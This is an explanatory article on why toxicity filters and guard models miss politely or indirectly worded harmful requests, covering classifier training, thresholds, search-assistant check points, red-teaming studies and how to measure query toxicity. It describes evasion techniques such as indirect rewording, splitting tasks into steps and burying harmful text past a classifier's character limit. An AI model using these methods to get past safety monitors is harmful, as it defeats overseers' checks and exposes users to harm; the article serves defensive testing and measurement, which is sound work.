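# Low-toxicity adversarial prompts: why toxicity filters miss them, how query toxicity and diversity are measured, and how search assistants can be moderated

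## Toxicity scores, input filters and search assistants

An adversarial prompt is a request that a person or program writes to make an AI assistant produce or cite harmful content. Some adversarial prompts are openly abusive or threatening, but low-toxicity ones sound harmless. They can therefore get past toxicity filters, which are programs that estimate how offensive a text sounds and block texts that score too high. Developers first built these filters for comment sections, where the offensive words themselves do the harm. With an assistant, most of the harm comes from the response. This matters especially for search assistants, which are language models that retrieve web pages and write an answer citing them, because a polite question can lead them to a harmful page.

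### How a toxicity classifier is made

Toxicity classifiers are trained on human judgments. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes training one to detect personal attacks on the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. The researchers paid online workers to judge whether each of about 116,000 comments contained a personal attack or harassment, with at least ten workers per comment. Only about 1% of ordinary comments did. To get enough examples, the researchers added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, and about 17% of those contained attacks or harassment. They then trained a model to predict the workers' judgments from a comment's text alone, without information about who wrote it or what came before it in the discussion.

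The model outputs a number between 0 and 1, whose meaning depends on how the model was trained. If seven of ten workers call a comment an attack, the developer can train the model on the share, 0.7, or on the majority verdict, "attack". A model trained on shares estimates what fraction of annotators would call a new comment an attack, and one trained on verdicts estimates how likely it is that most of them would. Wulczyn and colleagues got better predictions by training on shares, even when predicting the majority verdict. Either way, the toxicity score predicts how people will react to some wording, and people differ. The workers' agreement was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. The finished model did slightly better than the pooled judgment of three workers, which is a respectable result, though it also reflects how uncertain the workers' judgments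 are as a standard.

Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that closes at the end of 2026, made this approach widely available. According to Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is rude or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. The service also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and a few other attributes. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a rebuilt model trained on 38 million records drawn from comments that clients had sent to the service, again labelled by human annotators. The main output remained a single toxicity probability from 0 to 1.

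### From a score to a decision

Moderating with a toxicity score requires choosing a threshold and deciding what happens to text that scores above it. Coral, which makes comment software for news sites, set its default threshold at 0.8 on the Perspective score. If a comment exceeds the threshold, Coral warns the commenter and lets them rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, Coral holds it for a human moderator. An input filter, a classifier that checks a request before the assistant acts on it, can escalate in the same way or refuse the request outright.

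Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that the filter lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. At a threshold of 0.425, Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier caught 63% of personal attacks and flagged 0.34% of other comments. The following counts apply those rates to 100,000 ordinary comments, of which 0.9% are attacks.

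| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 567 | 333 | 900 |
| Other comments | 337 | 98,763 | 99,100 |
| Total | 904 | 99,096 | 100,000 |

The false negative rate is 333 out of 900, or 37%. The false positive rate is 337 out of 99,100, or about 0.3%. More than a third of flagged comments are still harmless, because harmless comments are so much more common than attacks. Overall accuracy is nearly useless here, since this filter is right about 99.3% of the time and a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.1% of the time.

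Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425 because they wanted to count attacks across the whole of Wikipedia, and at that threshold the misses and false alarms roughly cancel out. Someone who wants to block harmful requests would probably choose a different threshold. The 37% is also an average over people who mostly were not trying to get past a classifier. The false negative rate could be much higher on requests worded to get past the filter.

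### Guard models, and what current filters score

Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* contrasts Perspective, which predicts how other people will perceive a comment, with older tools that helped managers enforce specific policies. Guard models resemble the older tools because they apply a written policy. They are language models that a developer has trained or prompted to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe under that policy.

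Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, each call puts the text in a template that lists 14 hazard categories, from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters. The model then generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories that the text violates. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 as the latest version, which checks both prompts and responses. For the original Llama Guard, Meta supplied separate templates for the user's and the assistant's messages, and developers could adapt them to custom categories. Many such models now exist. The benchmark paper *TRACE* (2026) describes several, including two from Alibaba: Qwen3Guard, which its developers trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, and YuFeng-XGuard, which can apply user-defined categories.

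According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the company's moderation model checks content against 13 categories. For each category, it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1, which is the model's confidence that the content belongs there. Some categories, such as harassment and hate, overlap with toxicity in Jigsaw's sense, but others don't, such as "illicit", which covers advice or instruction on committing illicit acts even when it is politely worded. The guide advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and warns that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

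Some categories are more reliable than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which measures how well the scores separate matching from non-matching content across all thresholds (1 is perfect). The area is 0.950 for sexual content, 0.832 for harassment, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. These comparisons are rough, because the measure depends on how common each category is in the test data, and OpenAI ran the tests in September 2024. It is still a little concerning that illicit advice and self-harm instructions are among the weaker categories, since politely worded requests would tend to fall there.

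Microsoft's filter, Azure AI Content Safety, instead rates how severe the consequences of showing the content would be. Microsoft's *Harm categories* page describes a scale from 0 to 7 for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The operator chooses whether flagging begins at low, medium or high severity.

A 0.8 from Perspective is the estimated chance that people would find a text toxic, a 0.8 from OpenAI is the model's confidence that the text fits a category, and a 6 from Microsoft is a severity rating. To convert between these scores, one would have to run the filters on the same texts and compare the results. The percentage of queries labeled toxic therefore means little unless one knows which filter labeled them and at what threshold.

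### Inside a search assistant

A chatbot without search answers from what its model learned in training. A search assistant adds material that nobody vetted beforehand. Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Goes Wrong*, write the process in two steps. The user sends a query *q*, and a retrieval operation *R* returns a set *D* of *k* web pages or snippets:

*R*(*q*) → *D* = {*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₖ}

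The language model *M* then takes the query and the pages together and writes an answer *r*, which contains references to pages in *D*:

*M*(*q*, *D*) → *r*

The assistant need not cite everything it retrieves. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined seven commercial products in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*. They found that most return the answer, references attached to particular passages of it, and a longer list of all the pages accessed, which the user usually has to click to see. At the time, Microsoft's Copilot showed only the pages it cited. An outside tester may therefore not be able to see all of *D*.

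A check can sit at four places along this path:

- The query *q*. An input filter here is cheap and runs before any search takes place, but it has only the user's words to go on.
- The web address of each page in *D*. The operator can compare addresses with lists of known harmful sites, or run a classifier on them, without analysing the pages themselves.
- The content of each page. This is the direct way to find harmful text or images. It also means processing several pages for every question, and Ou and colleagues point out that the user may have to wait longer for an answer.
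- The answer *r*. A check here can catch harmful statements in the assistant's own text, though a clean answer may still link to a harmful page.

Microsoft offers four "intervention points" for checking agents, which are assistants that can use tools such as search: the user's input, the call the agent proposes to send to a tool, the content the tool returns, and the final output. For a search assistant, the tool call would contain the search terms, which may differ from what the user typed, and the tool's response would contain the retrieved material. The two tool checks are still preview features, and an operator has to configure them. Microsoft gives the example of an agent set to check for violence only in the user's input and the final output, which leaves the tool's response unchecked for violence. OpenAI's service can score a request and the generated answer together, but when an application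 streams the answer as the model writes it, OpenAI supplies the scores only after the answer is complete. A developer who wants to stop a harmful answer before anyone reads it has to hold the text back until then.

Ou and colleagues distinguish three risks. Response risk is the risk that *r* contains harmful content. Citation risk is the risk that a page cited in *r* contains harmful text or images, whether or not the answer does. Combined risk is the risk that both are harmful. Figures for citation risk are comparable only if they all include these combined cases or all exclude them. Ou and colleagues credit this division to Luo and colleagues, whose own scale is different. It runs from none through low and medium to high, depending on how the assistant presents a malicious site. Citing one directly in the answer counts as high risk, while citing one with an explicit warning counts as medium.

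Luo and colleagues also describe a developer who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after following code that ChatGPT Search had generated. The code led to a site impersonating a cryptocurrency service. The developer sent the site a private key, and the money was gone within half an hour. A toxicity filter would probably not have flagged the developer's request, because it was an ordinary request for programming help.

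### What red teaming is for

Red teaming means attacking a system to test it, for its owner's benefit. The tester writes or generates adversarial prompts, records which ones lead to harmful results, and reports the failures to the developers, ideally before release. Testers of commercial search assistants usually work from outside. Ou and colleagues, who audited four such assistants, assume a tester who can submit queries and read the replies but has no access to the model, the retrieval system or the safety filters.

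Such a tester has good reason to keep query toxicity low. If the input filter blocks a query, or the model refuses it outright, the test yields no information about retrieval or citation. A set of crude, abusive queries may therefore make an assistant look safe even if its later stages have no protection. Toxicity filters are designed to catch openly offensive requests, so the failures the owner does not yet know about are also more likely to be among requests that pass the filter.

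The queries should also vary. A thousand rewordings of one successful query mostly expose the same weakness, so their success rate would measure that weakness instead of the assistant as a whole. The owner could also bring that rate close to zero by blocking a single phrase. Ou and colleagues therefore ask for a broad and representative set of test cases, with queries that differ in wording and meaning and are more than minor revisions of one another.

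Toxicity and diversity scores are of little use without a third measure, the share of queries that led the assistant to produce or cite something harmful. A list of questions about gardening, cookery and train times would score very low on toxicity and very high on diversity, but would elicit almost no harmful responses.

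## Why a harmful request can get a low toxicity score

How offensive a request sounds, what the user wants from it and what the system returns can each change while the other two stay the same. A harmful request can therefore sound inoffensive and get a low toxicity score, though developers and testers sometimes treat a low score as a sign that a request is safe.

### Wording, purpose and outcome

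| What changes | Example | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | One traveller politely asks when the next train leaves. Another asks the same thing with a string of insults. Both get the same timetable. | Higher for the insults |
| Purpose | A visitor asks when a museum closes. A thief planning a burglary asks in the same words and gets the same answer. | The same |
| Outcome | Someone searches for a program's download page and gets the publisher's site. A week later the same search returns an imitation of that site, which carries malware. | The same |

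An input filter can use only the query, so it must give the visitor and the thief the same score, and the download search the same score in both weeks.

The text of a request may reveal only part of its purpose. A careful reader can often tell what a polite request is asking for, even if the request never names it. A classifier that misses this makes a mistake that a better one might avoid. But the thief's question about closing times contains nothing about the plan, so no reader could detect it from the text.

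### Training labels that follow offensive words

A polite request for help with a crime contains no personal attack or harassment, so a low score correctly predicts how Wulczyn and colleagues' workers would label it. The score can mislead an operator who uses it to decide whether an assistant can safely respond, because it doesn't measure that.

Perspective API has the same limitation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. It points out that Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but its labelling scheme let annotators mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. Neither condition has much to do with whether someone could use the text, or the reply to it, to do harm. Researchers nevertheless used Perspective to evaluate language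 models in 61 of the papers, in some cases to flag offensive red-teaming queries.

Even as measures of offensiveness, these scores depend heavily on particular words. Swearwords and slurs appear mostly in comments that annotators mark as toxic, so a model can reduce its training error by weighting those words heavily. According to its documentation, Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data, scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Hartmann and colleagues also cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. The model had presumably learned the English word much better.

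*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five other commercial services with five million queries and found similar problems. The services often relied on the names of social groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. All five let through too much hate speech that used coded language, although OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the rest.

### From comments to requests

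People commenting on an article mostly state their views, while people using an assistant mostly ask questions or give instructions. The comments used to train a classifier may therefore include few harmful instructions.

*TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 10,166 prompts that people typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in March and April 2023. Four researchers labelled each prompt as toxic or not, and 7.1% were toxic. They also labelled "jailbreaking" prompts, which use harmless-looking text to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content. These make up 1.75% of the dataset.

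They then ran existing detectors on half of the data and trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on several datasets for comparison. In the table, precision is the share of flagged prompts that are toxic. Recall is the share of toxic prompts that the detector flags, so it equals 100% minus the false negative rate. Jailbreak recall is the share of jailbreaking prompts that the detector flags.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Jailbreak recall |
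|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw's comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 4.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

Perspective was nearly always right when it flagged a prompt, but it missed 97% of the toxic prompts, catching roughly ten of about 360 in the test half. HateBERT had much higher recall, but its precision was no better than flagging prompts at random would give.

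The last two rows are the best evidence that the change of setting is the cause, because they use the same model and differ only in training data. Adding more of the older data didn't close the gap. When Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six older datasets combined, recall reached only 37.2%, and jailbreak recall 5.1%. Some of ToxicChat's advantage probably comes from its labels, though. The same four people labelled the training and test halves, so the model could learn their standards as well as the style of the prompts.

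The way the researchers built the dataset also makes Perspective look slightly more accurate than it is. To save work, they labeled many prompts with a Perspective score below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading them. In a trial, this shortcut missed one toxic prompt out of 48. Any others it missed would be labeled non-toxic in the dataset, so Perspective's low scores for them would not count as errors.

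A year later, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) used the same data in *Toxicity Detection for Free*. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. OpenAI's moderation model then caught 39% of the toxic prompts, and the original Llama Guard caught 50%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that they prompted to act as a detector, caught 72% while flagging 1.4% of harmless prompts. OpenAI may have changed its moderation model since the earlier test, but the rise from 12% to 39% suggests that many toxic prompts had scored higher than harmless ones without reaching the default cut-off.

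These rates also depend heavily on which prompts a tester uses. Hu and colleagues found that only 14.9% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts scored above 0.5 on OpenAI's scale, compared with 71.5% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations.

### Implied meaning

Some texts are hostile or harmful without containing any offensive words. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) call this implicit toxicity. A writer can convey it through euphemism, sarcasm or metaphor, or by relying on what the reader already knows. Wen and colleagues compared how often classifiers missed toxic texts in several existing datasets.

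| Dataset | Missed by Perspective | Missed by OpenAI moderation | Missed by a prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive Twitter (explicit) | 14.1% | 73.2% | 6.2% |
| ToxiGen (implicit, machine-written) | 72.3% | 67.9% | 9.2% |
| Latent Hatred (implicit, from hate groups on Twitter) | 72.9% | 74.6% | 11.4% |

Perspective missed about five times as many of the implicit texts as of the explicit ones. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the explicit tweets were collected by searching for offensive keywords, and a classifier that relies on such words will do well on them. OpenAI's service missed about as many explicit texts as implicit ones, so implied meaning can't be the main reason for its misses. Its categories at the time may not have covered ordinary offensive language.

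The prompted model in the last column did better, missing only about one implicit text in ten. It was Davinci-003, an OpenAI language model from 2022 with no special training as a toxicity classifier, so general language models could already recognize implied hostility then. However, these texts were statements of opinion, and implied requests may be harder to recognize.

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition to find prompts for image generators that seemed safe but produced unsafe images. The 88 participants submitted about 1,500 prompt-image pairs. Five trained raters judged each pair, and the researchers ran the prompts through five text classifiers, counting a prompt as unsafe if any classifier gave it a high probability of harm.

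| | Classifiers: safe | Classifiers: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Raters: safe | 43.9% | 8.6% |
| Raters: unsafe | 32.8% | 14.8% |

The classifiers passed about 69% of the prompts that people considered unsafe, and these made up nearly a third of all the prompts. Quaye and colleagues attribute this to context clues that people notice and classifiers miss. The human ratings are also imperfect. The researchers counted a prompt as unsafe unless at least three of the five raters called it safe, so doubtful cases counted as unsafe. On test items with known answers, the raters judged 82% of prompts and 92% of images correctly.

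Newer guard models still have trouble with implied meaning. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its guard model missed some indirectly phrased requests and some requests for persuasive misinformation that looked like ordinary writing tasks. The model also missed some prompts that were harmful only in the context of the wider conversation, which it does not receive. Splitting a harmful task into steps has a similar effect. *AgentHazard* (2026) reports that no guard model flagged more than 5% of the first steps of harmful multi-step tasks, and that the best one flagged 27% of the full task descriptions.

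### Long texts with little harmful content

A classifier usually gives one score to a whole text, so a harmful sentence may affect the score less in a longer text. A 25-word sentence makes up a quarter of a 100-word message but only 1% of a 2,500-word document. According to the 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of its input, or roughly 80 English words, and its published documentation doesn't mention this limit. Harmful text beyond the limit doesn't affect the score.

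Guard models accept much longer inputs, but length can still cause errors. *LongGuard* (2026) describes a test that places a short text with a known label inside a long neutral one and checks whether the guard still gives the right verdict. It distinguishes two possible causes of failure: the harmful passage may be too small a share of the input, or the length itself may make the guard unreliable. Splitting a document into pieces and scoring each one would address both problems, while moving the harmful passage to the front would help only if position matters.

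The share of harmful text in a prompt seems to affect how well models detect it. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested general language models as detectors of toxic, offensive and hateful content in long prompts. The models balanced precision and recall best when about a quarter of the text was harmful, and did worse when the share was very low or very high.

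Most search queries are a few words long, so dilution will rarely explain a query's low score. It matters more when a user pastes in a document or an operator uses the same classifier to check web pages.

### Harm that isn't in the query

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) showed that a chatbot's offensive reply may have little to do with how offensive the question was. They used a language model to write half a million conversation-starting questions and put them to a chatbot based on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. A classifier then judged whether each question and each reply was offensive.

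It rated 2.3% of the questions and 3.7% of the replies as offensive. In 3.1% of all exchanges, an inoffensive question received an offensive reply. About 84% of the offensive replies therefore followed inoffensive questions, and a perfect filter for offensive questions would have prevented only the other 16%. About a quarter of the offensive questions received an offensive reply, compared with about 3% of the inoffensive ones, but there were so few offensive questions that they accounted for only a small share of the offensive replies.

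The share of offensive replies that follow inoffensive questions depends on where the questions come from. Perez and colleagues also tried 2,598 questions that paid human testers had written to provoke chatbots, and 36% of those were offensive. Of these exchanges, 11.7% ended in an offensive reply. Again, 3.1% combined an inoffensive question with an offensive reply, so only about a quarter of the offensive replies followed inoffensive questions. A query filter would seem far more useful to an operator who tested it on the human questions than to one who tested it on the machine-written ones.

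The classifier that produced all these figures at first flagged 3.5 times as many questions as replies. It had been trained on conversations in which a human tester always spoke first, and the researchers suspected that it was reacting to the text's position in the conversation. They corrected for this by putting "Hello" before each question, so that the question no longer came first, and the share of questions flagged fell by a factor of 3.5. The measured toxicity of a set of queries can therefore depend on details unrelated to their meaning.

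The chatbot is from 2021, so its 3.7% failure rate can't be used to estimate how often current assistants fail. In a second example, from *Adversarial Nibbler*, prompts for images passed both human and machine review and still led to harm. Among prompts that both the raters and the classifiers judged safe, 64.1% had produced an image that the raters judged unsafe. This figure doesn't measure how often safe prompts produce unsafe images in general, because participants submitted a prompt only after they had found an image they considered unsafe.

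In these two studies, the harm came from the model that generated the reply or image. With a search assistant, harm can also come from the web. For the developer who lost $2,500, the danger came from a site that someone else had built. The owner of a page can also change it after the assistant's developers have finished testing. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found, using 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven models, that even an accurate label on the prompt doesn't determine whether the interaction is safe.

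### How current guards respond to wording

Guard models apply a written policy, so in principle they should judge what the user is requesting, however it is worded. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested how far they do this, using 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Karne prepared three versions of each request with the same aim, which was only implied in one, stated directly in another and stated bluntly in the third. Language models checked that the purpose had stayed the same, and two people confirmed this on a sample.

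The study fixed each guard's threshold at the level where the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The middle columns of the table give the share of the 647 requests that each guard flagged.

| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |

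Karne also put all the requests to an assistant model, Gemma 4, which answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. These requests matter most in practice, and the last column shows how many of them each guard let through. Even with the softer wording, two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer for 86% of these requests, judging by what the original request had asked for.

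The guard and the assistant therefore tend to fail on the same requests. Among the indirect versions, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the requests Gemma refused but only 4% of those Gemma answered, so a guard is less useful as a backup than its average performance suggests. Adding more guards did little to help. With the overall false positive rate held at 1%, a combination of all seven monitors in the study missed 184 of the 344 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone.

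Karne also looked for the cause inside Qwen3Guard, which represents text as long lists of numbers as it processes it. Karne measured how these numbers shift on average from the indirect to the blunt version of a request, then added that shift while the guard processed indirect requests, leaving the text unchanged. The guard then flagged 100% of the requests that Gemma had answered, up from 26%. A shift calculated from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. This suggests that the guard treats bluntness itself as evidence of harm, much as older classifiers treated swearwords. However, this result covers only one guard and one kind of intervention, and the guard may also use other information.

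Having a written policy is not enough to make a model flag harmful requests consistently across different wordings. Llama Guard 3 applies one, yet its flag rate varied most with the wording. Karne gave Llama Guard's policy to gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons about whatever policy the operator supplies, and its flag rate varied least. The difference must come from how the models apply the policy. The rate for gpt-oss-safeguard was steadier partly because the model did worse on blunt requests, missing about a quarter of them, but it was also the best of the four models on indirect ones.

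Policy-based guards now catch a much larger share of harmful requests than Perspective did in 2023, when it caught under 3% of toxic prompts in ToxicChat. The best guard in Karne's test caught 59% of indirect requests, but the two tests used different prompts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Karne's requests were all single messages in English, and the study did not include Llama Guard 4.

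### Whether a better classifier would solve the problem

The misses caused by wording largely reflect weaknesses in particular classifiers, and retraining can reduce them. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests in all three versions and tested it on the others. Among the indirect requests that Gemma answered, the share that the guard caught rose from 24% to 98%. But the retrained guard also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, up from 0.6%, because it had only seen indirect wording in harmful examples. Adding harmless requests in the same three versions to the training data reduced these false alarms to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests.

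The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar prompts. Across 24 other collections of harmful prompts, this version of the guard caught 55% on average, up from 44% before retraining. It also flagged 9% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, up from 0.4%.

Better training may also help a classifier recognise purpose. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that safety classifiers improve when their training takes the user's intent into account. In one set-up, the model writes a sentence about the user's goal before it labels the prompt as harmful or safe. Earlier messages in the conversation could also help, since they sometimes reveal what a single message leaves out. But if the museum thief never mentions his plans, a filter could stop him only by refusing to tell anyone when the museum closes.

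An input filter runs before the search, so however well it is trained, it cannot check the page that will cause the harm. A classifier could learn from past searches that some kinds of query, such as those for free downloads, lead to bad pages more often than others. The operator could use that estimate of risk to decide which searches need closer checks. But if the operator blocked those queries, many of the people turned away would be looking for ordinary software. The operator has to run a particular search and check the results to find out whether it returns the publisher's site or the imitation.

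## Measuring the toxicity of a set of queries

Testers usually report query toxicity as a single percentage, the share of queries flagged as toxic. It shows roughly how many of the queries a toxicity filter would stop before the search began. The percentage depends on several choices, and changing one of them can double or halve it even though the queries stay the same. A tester can make the choices in this order:

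1. Decide whether to score the query, the answer or the cited pages. If more than one matters, score each separately.
2. Choose the detectors. The best way to predict whether queries will pass a particular input filter is to run that filter. To describe how offensive the queries sound, use a detector that is independent of the system under test.
3. Fix each detector's threshold before scoring anything. Someone who chooses it afterwards can choose the one that gives the result they hoped for.
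4. Decide how to combine the verdicts of several detectors.
5. Have people read a sample of the queries, including some that no detector flagged.
6. Report all of these choices with the result, along with the model versions and the date of scoring.

### Query toxicity and answer toxicity

In red-teaming papers, "toxicity" often means the toxicity of the answer, because red teamers want prompts that make a model respond badly. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trained one model to write test prompts and rewarded it when a classifier gave the target model's reply a high toxicity score. They defined the "quality" of a set of prompts as the percentage of replies that scored above a threshold. A set could therefore score high on quality even if none of its prompts were offensive.

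Perez and colleagues reported how often the questions and the replies were offensive. Their most aggressive question-writing method drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but at most 19% of the questions from methods of that type were offensive themselves. Using the reply figure to measure query toxicity would therefore overstate the share of offensive questions by a factor of at least two.

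Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, also scored prompts and continuations separately. They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's 0-to-1 toxicity scale, and split each sentence in half to make a prompt and a continuation. The prompts averaged 0.29 and the continuations 0.38. The correlation between them was -0.08, so a prompt's score was almost useless for predicting the score of its continuation. About 22% of the prompts scored above 0.5, but this doesn't show how common toxic text is on the web, because the researchers deliberately chose many high-scoring sentences.

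Five language models then continued each prompt 25 times. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and for 50% of the non-toxic ones. With 25 attempts per prompt, the rate can reach 50% even if toxic continuations are rare. If every continuation had an independent 2.7% chance of being toxic, about half of the prompts would produce at least one. These models are from 2020 or earlier, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. Reporting toxic and non-toxic prompts separately is still a good model for audits, because it shows how often inoffensive prompts lead to offensive text.

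### Mean, share and distribution

Suppose that a detector scores three sets of 100 queries, and that the tester counts a query as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

| Scores in the set | Mean | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A: all 100 queries score 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% |
| B: 90 score 0 and 10 score 1 | 0.10 | 10% |
| C: 90 score 0.45 and 10 score 0.55 | 0.46 | 10% |

Sets A and B have the same mean, although B contains ten extremely offensive queries and A contains none. The mean is therefore a poor guide to how many queries a filter would block. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that messages moderators had deleted from its dataset had a higher average Detoxify toxicity score than those they had kept, but both averages were low. These averages don't show whether a few deleted messages scored very high or whether moderators deleted most of them for reasons that Detoxify doesn't measure.

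Sets B and C have the same share above 0.5, but lowering the threshold to 0.4 would leave B at 10% and raise C to 100%. Published thresholds differ by far more than 0.1. For Perspective, Gehman and colleagues used 0.5 and Lin and colleagues used 0.7. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, used Detoxify with a threshold of 0.1, as did *ShareChat* (2025), a later collection from several chatbots.

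A histogram of all the scores would distinguish the three sets. It is harder to quote than a single number, and it doesn't show which queries got which scores, so two detectors could produce the same histogram while scoring nearly every query differently. Some guard models return only "safe" or "unsafe", so there are no scores to plot. Where scores exist, testers are most useful to readers when they publish the score of each query, because readers can then apply any threshold.

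### Combining several detectors

Suppose three detectors each flag 10% of a set of 1,000 queries. If their flags are independent, the expected counts are as follows.

| Number of detectors that flag a query | Queries |
|---|---|
| None | 729 |
| One | 243 |
| Two | 27 |
| Three | 1 |

If three detectors each flag 10% of queries independently, the share counted as toxic depends on how their results are combined. Under an any-of-three rule, at least one detector must flag a query, and the share is 1 - 0.9³, or 27.1%. Under a majority rule, at least two must flag it, and the share is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, which is nearly ten times lower for the same queries.

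If each of three detectors flags 10% of the queries and they always agree, the any-of-three rule and the majority rule both give 10%. If no two detectors ever flag the same query, the any-of-three rule gives 30% and the majority rule gives zero. If every flagged query gets exactly two flags, both rules give 15%. Readers therefore can't work out the combined figure from the individual rates unless they also know how much the flags overlap.

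In practice, different detectors flag partly overlapping sets of messages. In *WildChat*, Detoxify flagged 8.12% of users' messages and OpenAI's moderation model flagged 6.05%. Both flagged the same 3.73%, far more than the 0.5% expected if the detectors were independent, and at least one flagged 10.46%. Any of the four measured rates could be defended as the toxicity rate of the messages.

A single detector may also use an any-of rule. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a dataset that came with OpenAI's moderation results, in which the overall flag was positive if at least one of eleven categories was positive. Such a flag can be misleading if one category dominates. In *WildChat*, sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's model flagged, and a sexual message need not be rude or abusive.

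Toxicity figures can't be compared between papers that use different rules for calling a query toxic. Ou and colleagues counted a query as toxic if any of three detectors flagged it, which gave a query toxicity of 23.6%. A majority vote on the same queries might have given a much lower figure. Comparing two sets of queries requires scoring both with the same detectors, thresholds and rule.

The any-of rule, which counts a query as toxic if any detector flags it, is the cautious choice for testing a claim that queries sound harmless, because no single detector can have flagged more than the combined share. However, it also collects every detector's false alarms. Three independent detectors that each flag 2% of harmless queries would together flag almost 6%. Reporting each detector's share next to the combined one lets readers see how much the rule raised the total.

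### Checking a sample by hand

Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's ratings of 100 web documents with their own judgments and found 88% agreement. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80%. The difference may be partly chance with samples this small, but it is a reason to recheck a detector on machine-written queries even if it has done well on human comments.

The sample should include queries that no detector flagged, because any toxic queries the detectors missed will be among them. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 1,000 queries. People read all 100 and judge 80 of them toxic. They also read a random 100 of the other 900 and judge 5 toxic, which suggests about 45 among the 900. The estimated total is 125, or 12.5%, compared with the detector's 10%. This estimate is rough, because 5 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%, which would put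 the total between roughly 95 and 180.

Testers who can't label a sample of their own sometimes borrow error rates measured elsewhere. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) discusses the general problem of estimating a true share from an imperfect judge. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. If *p* is the share flagged, the true share *θ* follows from

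*θ* = (*p* + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

In the example, the detector caught 80 of an estimated 125 toxic queries, so its sensitivity was 64%. Its specificity was 97.7%. With these values and *p* = 10%, the formula again gives 12.5%.

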